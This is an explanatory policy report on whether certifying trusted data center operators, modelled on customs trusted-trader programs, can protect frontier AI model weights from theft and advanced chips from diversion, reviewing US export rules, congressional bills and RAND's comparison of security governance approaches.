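# Certifying trusted data centers to protect frontier AI model weights and computing power

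## What a trusted data center certificate would protect, and how trusted-trader programs work

A trusted data center certificate is a formal finding that a data center operator meets a set list of security and compliance requirements. An operator that passes vetting by a government agency or private body gets lighter checks or easier access to advanced AI chips. Governments and researchers have proposed such schemes because data centers now hold the most capable AI models and the computing power that trains and runs them, both of which foreign states want. Much of the idea comes from customs, where the United States has given vetted firms fewer cargo inspections since 2001. It is an open question whether vetting an operator once and checking it from time to time can protect these assets from theft by states.

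### Theft and diversion

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They encode the model's core capabilities, according to RAND, a US research institute. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other hardware without the owner's safeguards and without paying for the training. That training can cost hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and labor, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Computing power is the capacity of chips to do calculations, which the chips' owner can use directly or rent out over the internet.

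Below, "theft" means copying model weights without authorization. "Diversion" means supplying chips, or rented access to their computing power, to users or places the rules prohibit.

Stolen model weights can't be recalled, and the thief can make more copies. Because the owner still has a working copy, the theft may go unnoticed for months or forever. Chips are diverted in batches that each add a limited amount of computing power. A regulator who discovers the diversion can stop the next shipment, though chips already running in a hostile country are much harder to get back. Rented computing power is easier to cut off, because the provider can close the account on the day it learns who is behind it.

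So a certificate protects less effectively against theft of model weights than against diversion. A certifier that catches a bad operator after six months of diversion has at least limited the loss. But if someone copied the weights during those six months, withdrawing the certificate would not recover them.

The operator's role also differs. In a diversion case, the operator may be the culprit, reselling chips or renting them to a customer it knows it should refuse, or it may have asked too few questions. In a theft case, the operator is more often the victim, or the employer of a dishonest insider. Checking a firm's owners and customers is a reasonable test of its honesty, but it reveals little about whether the firm's network can keep out a foreign intelligence service.

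The size of model weights helps the defender. IAPS points out that frontier weights (those of the most capable models of the day) run to terabytes, so nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation, as an employee could with an algorithm. An intruder has to move the file out through the main network, the separate network that administrators use to manage the machines, or some covert channel. Sending a terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second and about nine days at ten megabits per second, a rate that is easier to hide in ordinary traffic. An operator that limits and monitors outgoing data therefore has a real chance of noticing the theft.

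The data center has that chance only with copies that leave from its own building. Weights also pass through the model developer's systems, and a data center certificate would not by itself cover how the developer hires its engineers or what access it gives them.

### How much computing power smugglers divert

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Together, those chips have as much computing power as one or two cutting-edge AI supercomputers as of early 2026. The estimate excludes computing power that barred users rented remotely.

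The amount of smuggling is also quite uncertain. Jacob Feldgoise, the CSET researcher whom Tavenner interviewed, explains that indictments and investigative journalism have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security have built statistical models on top of those cases to estimate the total. The models depend on an assumption about how much smuggling goes undetected, and Feldgoise says it makes a big difference whether that share is 50% or 90%. At 50%, the true total is twice what investigators have found, and at 90% it is ten times as much.

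Feldgoise gives two reasons why AI chips are easy to smuggle. US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but the chips are made outside the country, where American law enforcement has trouble detecting or stopping diversion. The designers also often do not sell to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and it can be diverted at any of these sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and checks on end users overseas.

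A certificate for data center operators would address only part of this, because the middlemen in the chain do not run data centers and nobody would vet them. The certificate could give the seller a vetted destination, which ought to make a large order from an unknown buyer stand out.

Counts of chips hide large differences in what each chip can do. US export rules therefore use a measure called total processing performance (TPP). It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on:

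TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The rules count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations and use the bit length that gives the highest result. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of roughly 15,800. The older A100 performs 312 trillion, for a TPP of about 5,000, just above the threshold of 4,800 that the Commerce Department adopted in October 2023. TPP can be added across chips, and ten thousand H100s total about 158 million, so a government can set a limit for a whole data center or country without naming chip models. TPP is a theoretical peak and does not account for memory and networking, which often determine how fast a real cluster runs.

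### What is publicly known about stolen weights

There is no comparable estimate for theft. As of early December 2026, no company or government appears to have publicly confirmed that anyone stole the weights of a frontier model. The best-known loss of control over weights was the leak of Meta's LLaMA model, whose weights someone posted on the forum 4chan about a week after Meta offered them to approved researchers in February 2023.

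The lack of a confirmed theft is not very reassuring, because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place, and a company that discovers the theft may not disclose it. IAPS notes that most AI companies have no obligation to report security incidents. OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no connection to a foreign government.

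Several publicly reported incidents are easy to confuse with the theft of weights. In one, a few workers at data-labeling vendors for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which they could access for roughly two weeks. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights. The models stayed on Anthropic's own systems, which is why the company could shut the contractors out.

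Distillation imitates some of a model's abilities without taking its weights. A developer sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In a September 2026 joint advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and three other Chinese firms of doing this to American models since at least late 2024, over millions of exchanges. A certificate that covered only the building's security would not prevent this, because the questions arrive through ordinary subscriptions, cloud services and resellers, and a model in a secure data center would answer them like any others.

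There is better evidence that states are trying. Anthropic warned investors in its 2026 stock market filing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The article, drawing on the Financial Times, also describes OpenAI hiring from the CIA and walling off parts of its offices, and Anthropic recruiting from the intelligence community to watch for threats among its own staff.

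The companies' defenses are not yet adequate. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes a former White House official who places both companies below the third of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic disputes how the press has described the assessments behind such ratings, saying RAND made them without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But Mehta also reports that Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, the attackers who matter most here.

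### Certificates, licenses, audits and legal duties

Proposals for securing data centers tend to run four different instruments together.

A certificate applies to an operator for a period and covers whatever the operator does within its scope. A firm without one can usually carry on under the ordinary rules. A license permits a particular act, such as shipping a given number of chips to a given buyer, and going ahead without it breaks the law. An audit produces findings, and someone else then has to decide what to do about them. A legal duty binds a firm whether or not it applied for anything, with penalties for failure.

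Real schemes mix these. BIS can name a foreign site a validated end user (VEU), which lets the site receive controlled goods without a separate license for each shipment. Legally this is an export authorization, but it works like a certificate because officials vet the recipient in advance instead of reviewing each shipment. A certificate can also become nearly mandatory if governments or large customers refuse to deal with firms that lack one.

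A firm that loses its certificate goes back to the treatment everyone else gets, rather than facing a penalty as it would for breaching a legal duty. The threat of losing the certificate is therefore only as strong as the advantage it gives. For chip exports that advantage can be large, since the alternative is a license application for every shipment. For the protection of weights inside the United States, it is much less clear what the certificate would relieve an operator from, because there is no routine federal inspection of data centers that hold weights. The reward would have to come from somewhere else, such as chips or government contracts.

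### How CTPAT works

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) started the American trusted-trader program, the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), in November 2001. The fullest recent description is *Supply Chain Security* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. Congress wrote CTPAT into law in the SAFE Port Act of 2006, which requires CBP to run the program properly but keeps it voluntary for firms.

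Almost 11,000 firms belonged to the program as of August 2025. Importers were the largest group, at 30 percent. Members also include exporters, customs brokers, port operators, foreign manufacturers in Canada and Mexico, and carriers by air, sea, rail and road. By the program's own count, members accounted for over 51 percent of US imports by value in fiscal year 2023.

1. **Application.** The firm submits documents showing how it complies with CTPAT's minimum security criteria.
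2. **Vetting.** CBP's supply chain security specialists review those documents and decide whether to admit the firm.
3. **Certification.** An admitted firm enters Tier 1, "Certified", and becomes conditionally entitled to benefits.
4. **Validation.** The specialists check whether the firm actually follows the practices it described, and also review practices elsewhere in its supply chain. A firm that meets the criteria moves to Tier 2, "Validated".
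5. **Higher status.** A firm whose practices go beyond the minimum can reach Tier 3, "Exceeding".

Benefits can thus begin at the third step, before anyone has validated the firm's practices. For cargo, this may be a sensible way to get firms to sign up. But a data center scheme that copied it would release chips or weights based on paperwork alone, and the weights could be stolen in full before validation took place.

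The minimum criteria fall into twelve groups, and CBP adapts them to each kind of business. Several would apply to a data center with little change. Members must screen job applicants and periodically check current employees, control who holds identification badges, put physical barriers around their facilities, and regularly test the security of their computer networks. They must have a written process for screening business partners, including checks for money laundering and terrorist funding. They must assess their own risks, train staff to report suspicious activity, keep upper management informed, and open an internal investigation as soon as they learn of a security incident. Other criteria are specific to shipping and cover inspecting vehicles and containers, controlling high-security seals, and preventing pests. The requirements can be demanding where CBP sees a particular danger.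 For example, sea carriers must have third parties audit the security of their vessels on high-risk routes at least five times a year.

The main benefit of membership is fewer inspections. CBP's Automated Targeting System applies a set of rules to every arriving shipment to calculate a risk score. CBP may lower the score as a member rises through the tiers, and a lower score generally makes an examination less likely. Members can also use faster lanes at land borders and seaports, receive reciprocal treatment from some foreign customs services, and consult CBP's specialists about threats in their region. CBP also benefits because it can focus its inspections on firms it knows less about.

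Under this arrangement, CBP can still open any container, and a member can never be sure that it won't. An exemption from chip licenses gives up more control, because officials no longer examine each shipment before it leaves. Any remaining checks must happen afterward, at the data center.

### Authorized economic operators

The European Union and many other customs systems use a similar status, the authorized economic operator (AEO). The European Court of Auditors (2023) describes the EU's program as a way to simplify customs procedures for reliable traders while securing international supply chains. National customs authorities grant the status, which is valid across the EU. A firm can hold it for customs simplifications, for security and safety, or for both. All applicants must be solvent, keep good commercial records and have a clean history of compliance with customs and tax rules. Applicants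 for customs simplifications must also show professional competence, while applicants for the security and safety status must meet security standards for premises, cargo, staff and business partners. Holders get fewer physical and documentary checks, priority when customs selects their goods for inspection, and sometimes advance notice of an inspection. The EU and the United States have recognized each other's security programs since 2012. The European criteria put more weight than CTPAT on whether a firm is solvent and has obeyed the law, which is more relevant to preventing diversion than theft.

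### Where the disagreement lies

Supporters and critics of trusted data centers disagree on five points. The first is whether anyone has written a standard demanding enough to stop a state attacker and precise enough for an inspector to apply. The second is how much of an operator's real practice a certifier would see, and how often it would look. The third is whether certified firms fail less often than others, since a certificate is worth little if they don't. The fourth is whether a certifier would withdraw the status from a large operator that has failed, and how quickly. The fifth is how independent the certifier would be from the firms it certifies, some of which may be paying its fees or supplying its experts.

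## The case for certifying trusted operators

Supporters of certification argue that governments have too few inspectors to check thoroughly where all advanced chips are and who is using them. A government could clear the firms it knows well and spend its time on the rest, as US customs officers do with cargo, rather than look briefly at everyone.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency can visit 100 of a region's 200 data centers each year, and that a visit always exposes diversion of computing power. The agency knows the operators of 120 sites well, and 1 percent of those sites are diverting. It knows little about the other 80, where the rate is 10 percent. On average, 9.2 sites are diverting in total. Visiting half of each group would catch an average of 4.6 of them, while visiting all 80 unfamiliar sites and 20 familiar ones would catch 8.2.

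The second plan does miss slightly more offenders at familiar sites, an average of one instead of 0.6. So it stops being better if a failure at a familiar site does more than ten times as much harm as a failure at an unfamiliar one. That could easily happen, since the largest cloud companies run sites many times the size of a small operator's, and only a few buildings hold frontier model weights. The argument works well for ordinary data centers, but a certifier that followed it would still keep inspecting the few sites with frontier weights, however well it knew the operator.

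Certification also gives operators a reason to pay for security. Twenty thousand chips at $30,000 each cost $600 million. If they stay useful for four years, every month they spend in a warehouse waiting for a license wastes $12.5 million. An operator that expects a certificate to save it four months could spend up to $50 million on guards, staff vetting and network monitoring and still come out ahead, at little cost to the government. A license for a single deal is probably a weaker incentive, because the firm has no lasting status to lose. But an operator with this motive will buy whatever security measures the certifier checks, and those may not be the ones that would stop a spy.

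Certification would get chips to buyers in friendly countries sooner. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave "quick and reliable" exports as a purpose of the data center validated end user program when it created the program in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024). Supporters add that a buyer who waits too long for American chips may turn to a Chinese supplier.

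Certification can also keep the hardware with an owner the government knows. If the certified firm has to keep the chips, nobody can lawfully resell them after they arrive, and officials have one company to question when any go missing.

Finally, a certificate can bind an operator to limits that the law doesn't impose on everyone. Until November 2026, US export controls did not generally stop a foreign data center from renting computing power to Chinese companies. BIS had held since 2009 that providing cloud computing was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An operator that wanted VEU status in 2024 could still have had to accept limits on such customers to get its chips.

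### The data center VEU of October 2024

BIS's existing VEU program covered sites in India and China. The October 2024 rule opened it to data centers in other countries where the most advanced chips needed a license, except countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), which include China. Firms could already ship the chips to close allies such as Japan and Britain without a license, so data centers there did not need the new status. An approved data center could receive chips and other items it needed without a license, except military equipment and a few other categories.

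An operator applying for certification lists its current and potential customers, unless the law forbids it, and discloses any dealings with organizations on US sanctions and export blacklists. It explains how it controls physical access to the building and digital access to the machines. Its information security plan covers cybersecurity, logging, staff vetting and incident handling. The plan also includes how much computing power each use requires, which officials can compare with later reports. A cloud provider has to explain how it manages its tenants' identities and access. The applicant also describes its network and service providers and shows how it will keep prohibited vendors out of its supply chain.

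Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments assess the application through the End-User Review Committee. They look at the applicant's record on export controls, its ability to meet the conditions, its relationships with American and foreign companies, and the export controls of the country where the site will be. They also consider whether the host government has given assurances about safe and secure use. A company can't give those assurances itself. Its national government has to raise the matter with the Commerce and State Departments, so a well-run private firm could wait a long time for its government to act.

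BIS grants the status in a letter that lists the permitted goods and sets conditions based on the risk. BIS's examples include barring people who work for entities of concern, admitting US inspectors "as necessary", and promising to "not provide computing power above prohibited thresholds" to entities or countries of concern. The operator can't pass the goods to anyone else in the country and may move them only to another of its own approved sites.

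Before the first shipment, the operator certifies to the exporter how it will use the goods and that it will comply with the program. It then reports to BIS every six months. Each report can include its inventory, when goods arrived and who received them, how it is using its computing power, and who its customers are.

This design is a serious defense against diversion. An inspector can count the chips in the building against the inventory. The customer list is less reliable, because a barred company can rent through a front company, but it gives investigators names to start from. The design does much less to prevent theft. Access controls and logging would help protect weights, but the application has no separate item for them, and an inventory of chips can't reveal that someone has copied a model.

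### The universal and national versions of January 2025

Three months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) split the data center VEU in two as part of its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule also imposed worldwide license requirements on advanced chips and a new export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models.

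One reason for the change was that several companies are often involved in running a data center. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, describes arrangements in which different parties own the building, guard it, own the computing hardware, run the digital security and use the hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security told companies in its guidance that the owner of the computing hardware should apply. This makes one company accountable, though it may have to vouch for guards who work for its landlord.

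The universal version was for firms from the United States and certain allied and partner countries. With a single authorization, such a firm could build data centers anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, according to a Census Bureau notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*. In return, it had to respect geographic limits on its computing power, measured in TPP. An American holder had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could place no more than a quarter outside the United States and 18 close allies, with no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. The national version was open to more firms and gave the holder a fixed allocation in a particular host country.

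The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to cap the total computing power that firms without validated end user (VEU) status could bring into most countries, which made the status much more valuable than a saving in paperwork. In the bureau's example, a company without VEU status uses up part of its host country's allocation whenever it gets a license. Once it becomes a national VEU, it needs no license, has its own allocation, and no longer has its chips counted against the country's. The host government therefore had its own reason to want local operators to qualify. But this benefit existed only because the same rule had made chips scarce for everyone else, so it would largely disappear if the caps were removed.

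BIS required companies to comply with most of the rule from May 15, 2025, but three paragraphs setting out baseline security obligations for VEUs would not take effect until January 15, 2026, as Hogan Lovells noted on JD Supra. A firm could in principle have received VEU status, and large shipments under it, up to eight months before those obligations applied. Like CTPAT's practice of granting benefits before validation, such a gap is tolerable for empty servers but not for a site that already hosts frontier weights.

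### Which VEU provisions survive

The Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it was abandoning the Diffusion Rule. It said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and undermined US diplomatic relations (Nextgov, *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*, 2025).

However, a press release doesn't repeal a regulation, so the legal status of the VEU provisions remained unclear for the next 18 months. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, on November 19, 2025, to determine whether the announcement itself counted as a rule. After BIS issued another chip rule in January 2026, lawyers at Baker McKenzie still warned that the formal rescission had not happened.

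It came on November 19, 2026, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about renting computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries. Its summary contains no mention of VEUs, so their fate has to be pieced together:

- BIS describes the rule as rescinding the worldwide license requirement "and other regulatory changes" that the Diffusion Rule made. The split into universal and national VEUs was one of those changes, according to a list in Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.
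- The VEU program is in part 748 of the export regulations, and part 748 is among the parts that the new rule amends.
- The rescission is not total. In Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the law firm reports that BIS removed "most" of the Diffusion Rule. The two provisions it singles out as kept are a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of a rule on foreign-made chips.

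Most likely, the universal and national versions are gone and the data center VEU of October 2024, which came from a separate rule, is available again in its original form. This is an inference, and a firm thinking of applying would want BIS to confirm it.

It is also unclear whether BIS ever authorized a data center under any version. An approval should be easy to find, because BIS lists approved end users in a supplement to its regulations and added a column for the type of VEU. The timing makes approvals unlikely. BIS replaced the original version after just over three months, which left little time for four departments and a foreign government to agree on an approval. BIS maintains that the Diffusion Rule, which created the universal and national versions, "has never been enforced". Unless an approved site is identified, the data center VEU remains a detailed plan with no known record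 of catching or preventing anything.

### The "trusted United States person"

Members of Congress have proposed a simpler status for American companies. It first appeared in the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a bipartisan bill from Senator Jim Banks whose main purpose was to give American buyers first refusal on chips that would otherwise go to countries of concern. Representative Brian Mast then included it in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), and Banks included it in the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). All three bills would tighten controls on chips for China while loosening them for trusted American firms elsewhere.

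Each bill would exempt a chip from licensing under certain sections of the export regulations if it was going to a permitted country and a trusted United States person would own and control it while it was in operation. BIS would have 90 days to ask for public comments and write detailed standards, which would have to include the conditions below.

| | GAIN AI Act (Senate, 2025) | AI OVERWATCH Act (House, 2025) | AI OVERWATCH Act (Senate, 2026) |
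|---|---|---|---|
| Security | "physical security, cybersecurity, and other measures" to prevent "illicit transfer or diversion" | "reasonable security standards", including "physical security, cybersecurity, remote access" and secure chip repair and disposal, to prevent "illicit transfer, diversion, or access" | As in the House bill, plus "robust know-your-customer standards" |
| Ownership | "not more than 10 percent of the ultimate beneficial ownership" in the hands of "any entity" based mainly in a country of concern | Same | "not more than an aggregate 10 percent" |
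| Location | The firm "may not transfer or install a majority" of its covered TPP "outside the United States" | Same | Same |
| Audit | "annual audit or attestation requirements" on the three conditions above | Same | Same, and also on the know-your-customer standards |
| Who may hold the chips | The trusted firm | The trusted firm or its subsidiaries | The trusted firm or its subsidiaries |

The wording improved from bill to bill. The GAIN AI Act does not mention remote access, so a firm could have met its security condition while renting computing power to anyone. The two later bills mention it, but only the Senate's OVERWATCH bill requires firms to check who their customers are. The word "aggregate" also matters because, without it, a lawyer could argue that two Chinese investors with 9 percent each both fall under the ownership limit.

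Drafting errors could have made the exemption useless or too broad. The GAIN AI Act would lift license requirements in sections 742.4 and 744.23 of the export regulations, but not in section 742.6, where the Bureau of Industry and Security places its country-based license requirement for advanced chips. Both OVERWATCH bills name section 742.6. The House version excludes only six named countries of concern, so its exemption would extend to other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Myanmar. The Senate version excludes all countries under a US arms embargo.

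All three bills have two weaknesses. The first is the phrase "audit or attestation", because an attestation could be just a signed statement from the firm unless BIS's regulations demanded more. A firm willing to lie to its regulator would presumably sign a false one. The second is that the security conditions concern the chips. Preventing unauthorized "access to covered integrated circuits" would make weights harder to steal, but none of the bills mentions weights or sets a level of attacker that the firm must be able to resist.

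The bills also include a preference for chips from factories that support "the revival of semiconductor manufacturing in the United States", which has no security purpose. A firm could be very secure and still do badly on this condition, or do well on it without being secure.

The Senate put a version of the GAIN AI Act into its annual defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final law that December. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House OVERWATCH bill in January 2026. Banks introduced the Senate version on April 30, 2026, and it went to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. Nothing in the summary of BIS's November 2026 rule suggests that any of these bills has since become law. The rule exempts American companies from a new license requirement for five countries, but the exemption depends on where they are headquartered and what they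 report, not on designation as a trusted person.

### One site under each design

An American cloud company might own 200,000 H100-class chips, with 150,000 at home and the rest in close allied countries. It wants to open a site in Bahrain with 20,000 more chips, or about 316 million TPP. Bahrain is a US military ally, but it is in a country group for which the most advanced chips require a license.

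Under the October 2024 VEU program, the company describes the Bahrain site to BIS, including its guards, network, staff rules and expected customers. Bahrain's government offers assurances to the Commerce and State Departments. Four departments review the file, BIS sends a letter with conditions, and the company certifies its compliance to the chip seller, after which the first chip can ship. The company has agreed to inspections by this point, but the process BIS describes does not include a visit, so officials may have approved a building that none of them has seen.

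With a universal VEU, BIS would have vetted the company once and would not need to approve the Bahrain site itself. The company would check its own chip totals against the limits before shipping. It would have 70,000 of its 220,000 chips abroad, or 32 percent, which is within the 50 percent limit. But Bahrain would hold 9 percent of the total, above the 7 percent allowed in a country outside the close allies, so the company would have to cut the site to about 15,000 chips.

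As a trusted United States person, the company could ship all 20,000. Officials would have checked its security standards, its shareholders and the share of its computing power located in the United States, and it would need an audit or attestation each year. None of the bills requires the company to submit a plan for Bahrain, or requires anything from Bahrain's government. A local subsidiary commonly owns the servers. Both OVERWATCH bills would allow this, but the wording of the GAIN AI Act is unclear on the point.

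Only the October 2024 design makes officials consider the site before the chips arrive, and it is also the slowest. The others rest on the idea that a good company will run a good site wherever it builds. This is fairly reasonable for diversion, because a large American company has a lot to lose from reselling its own servers. It is less reasonable for theft, because the Bahrain site would depend on local technicians, contractors and perhaps a landlord, any one of whom could give a spy a way in.

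### Whether "trusted" means American

Foreign governments and buyers object that these schemes rank countries by their closeness to Washington and present the ranking as a security measure. When the Diffusion Rule came out, the European Commission complained that it restricted chips for some EU members and not others, and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk. Only ten of the 27 member states were among the 18 countries the rule treated as close allies, so companies in Poland and Portugal faced limits that companies in Spain did not. Morrison Foerster notes that the Trump administration dropped the rule amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies.

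The objection has less force against the October 2024 VEU, which was open to foreign operators on the same terms as American ones. But those terms were demanding, because a foreign company had to give US agencies its customer list, let US officials inspect its premises, and get its own government to make promises to the US government.

This objection has the most force against the trusted United States person status, which a foreign company can't hold however good its security. The sponsors address this in the two OVERWATCH bills, which direct BIS to "consider options for securely expanding" the exemption to allies, but the GAIN AI Act has no such clause. Starting with American firms also has practical advantages. US prosecutors can reach their executives, records and assets without another government's help, and if a host country turns hostile, the company can shut off its machines there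 from the United States. The majority-at-home condition fits another aim of the bills, which is to preserve the American lead in installed computing power.

These are decent reasons to treat American firms differently when the concern is diversion, because enforcement after the fact is the main deterrent. They have little to do with theft, since a Dutch company may have better defenses than an American one.

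The bills also promise allies little. BIS would only have to consider options, with no deadline and no criteria for which allies or companies could qualify. An allied operator deciding today whether to spend $50 million on security would have no assurance that it could ever qualify, so for foreign firms the bills give up much of the incentive that makes certification attractive.

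## The case for legal duties and case-by-case licenses instead

A voluntary certificate binds only the operators that apply for it, so an operator that has poor security or means to rent chips to barred customers can avoid the rules by not applying. Some critics therefore want the law to require good security from every company that develops dangerous models, and others want to require official approval for each sale or use of advanced chips. Other opponents of certification would leave security to the companies, and some would not sell China advanced chips on any terms.

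### Security as a legal duty

When a spy copies a model, the developer loses some of its lead over competitors, while the rest of the country suffers any harm a hostile state does with the copy. That harm never appears in the developer's accounts.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion. A security program costing $50 million a year would lower the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points. The program is worth $20 million a year to the developer and $220 million to the country, so a developer that counts only its own losses won't buy it. A certificate would change that decision only if it brought the developer more than $30 million a year, and for weights held inside the United States it is hard to see how it could.

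A law can require the program and punish a developer that skips it. The penalty has to be large because some offenders will escape. If the program costs $30 million and inspectors catch one offender in three, the fine must exceed $90 million for compliance to be cheaper. A legal duty also applies to all competitors at once, so no developer is put at a disadvantage by paying for protection while its rivals save the money.

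### RAND's comparison of four approaches

The main study of how such a duty might work is RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025). It examines seven American regimes that enforce security standards in sectors including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and draws on earlier literature and interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Federal agencies set up some of the regimes and industry groups set up others, all because they believed the market alone would not produce adequate safeguards.

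The researchers identified four elements that a working regime needs:

- **Leadership and institutional capacity:** a body with the authority, money and expertise to run the regime.
- **Security requirements:** a statement of how firms must protect their systems, data and buildings.
- **Compliance verification:** audits, reports and other ways to find out whether firms meet the requirements.
- **Enforcement mechanisms:** penalties, or the withdrawal of benefits that a firm already has.

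Where one of these was weak, fewer firms complied and security gaps were more common. So a demanding standard can't make up for a lack of inspectors, and good inspectors achieve little if nobody acts on their findings.

Mitch and colleagues then sketched four approaches for AI developers. In one, government-enforced standards, Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department with power over every developer of high-risk models. The institute would require developers to register their models, submit security plans, and protect against attacks by nation-states. It would inspect sites in person, try to break into the systems itself, and receive incident reports and quarterly risk reports. It could impose rising penalties or suspend a developer's operations.

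Authorization for federal use would extend FedRAMP, the program that clears cloud services for US government agencies. A developer that wanted federal customers would have to pass an audit by an outside assessor, with stricter requirements for more sensitive uses. Under industry-led certification, a consortium of companies would write the standard, outside auditors would check the members, and a public registry would list those that passed. The last approach is self-regulation with some help from the government.

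Mitch and colleagues rated the four as follows:

| Approach | Level of security | Likelihood of compliance | Keeps the burden on industry low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation and collaboration | Low | Low | High |

Authorization for federal use and industry-led certification are both voluntary, so developers can stay away if the certifier asks for too much. That gives the certifier a reason to ask for less. A legal duty avoids this problem because nobody can opt out.

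A certificate that gives access to chips might work better than an industry certificate or one tied to federal contracts. Federal contracts are a minor part of many developers' business, and an industry certificate mainly helps a company's reputation, but an operator abroad has no business without advanced chips. RAND did not rate a certificate that offers chip access as the reward.

The ratings also deserve some caution because they are judgments drawn from case studies and interviews, and nobody measured how many thefts each kind of regime prevented. All seven cases are industries that already had a regime, so we can't tell from them how a similar industry would have fared without one. The study is also about model developers. A developer that rents its computing power would have to pass its duty on to the data center by contract, or Congress would have to extend the law to the operator.

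The researchers don't choose one approach. They argue that strict government standards may be justified if frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, and that lighter arrangements may be enough if the danger is smaller. Government-enforced standards would cost the industry the most, and the researchers warn that overly strict requirements could shut out small firms and hurt American competitiveness. Such standards would also need an act of Congress, which may take years. And an American security law would be hard to enforce at a Malaysian company's data center in Malaysia, unless the United States attached the requirements to the chips.

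### Leaving security to the companies

Supporters of self-regulation reply that a developer already has strong reasons to protect weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. Its engineers know their systems better than an inspector does, and they can change a defense in a week, while an agency may need a year to change a regulation. A company that must satisfy an outdated rule may spend its security budget on the wrong things.

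The government could still help without regulating anyone. Mitch and colleagues suggest joint work on standards, more sharing of threat intelligence, and more developer access to the government's penetration testing and personnel vetting. Some of this help would be hard to get elsewhere. For example, a company can't search classified records to find out whether a job applicant has ties to a foreign intelligence service.

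The drawback of self-regulation is uneven protection, because careless developers can ignore the government's offer of help. A spy needs only one poorly defended developer with a model worth stealing. Anthropic's admission in August 2026 that it could not yet withstand the most capable attackers also counts against self-regulation, since the company had both the money and the motive to do better. A legal duty might not have helped, because it can't supply defenses that nobody has built. But the government could also offer its intelligence and testers to companies under a legal duty, so the best part of the self-regulation proposal isn't a reason to avoid regulation.

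### Licensing the use of chips

The US government has mostly relied on licenses to prevent diversion. Until November 2026 these had a large gap. BIS did not treat cloud computing as an export, so a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent the same chip in another country. BIS took this position in a 2009 opinion, reaffirmed it in 2014, and reasoned similarly about software. If foreigners used a program on an American server but could not download it or receive its code, BIS did not consider the program exported, as Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

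The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows this gap. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around export restrictions. Unusually, BIS also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's license requirement applies to the chips, although some news coverage describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. Anyone who exports the chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to certain companies. Those companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

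The license requirement still applies to a chip after its first sale. If an operator buys chips to serve local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, the change of use can itself require a license. The requirement also covers American chips inside a foreign-made server, however small a part of the server they are.

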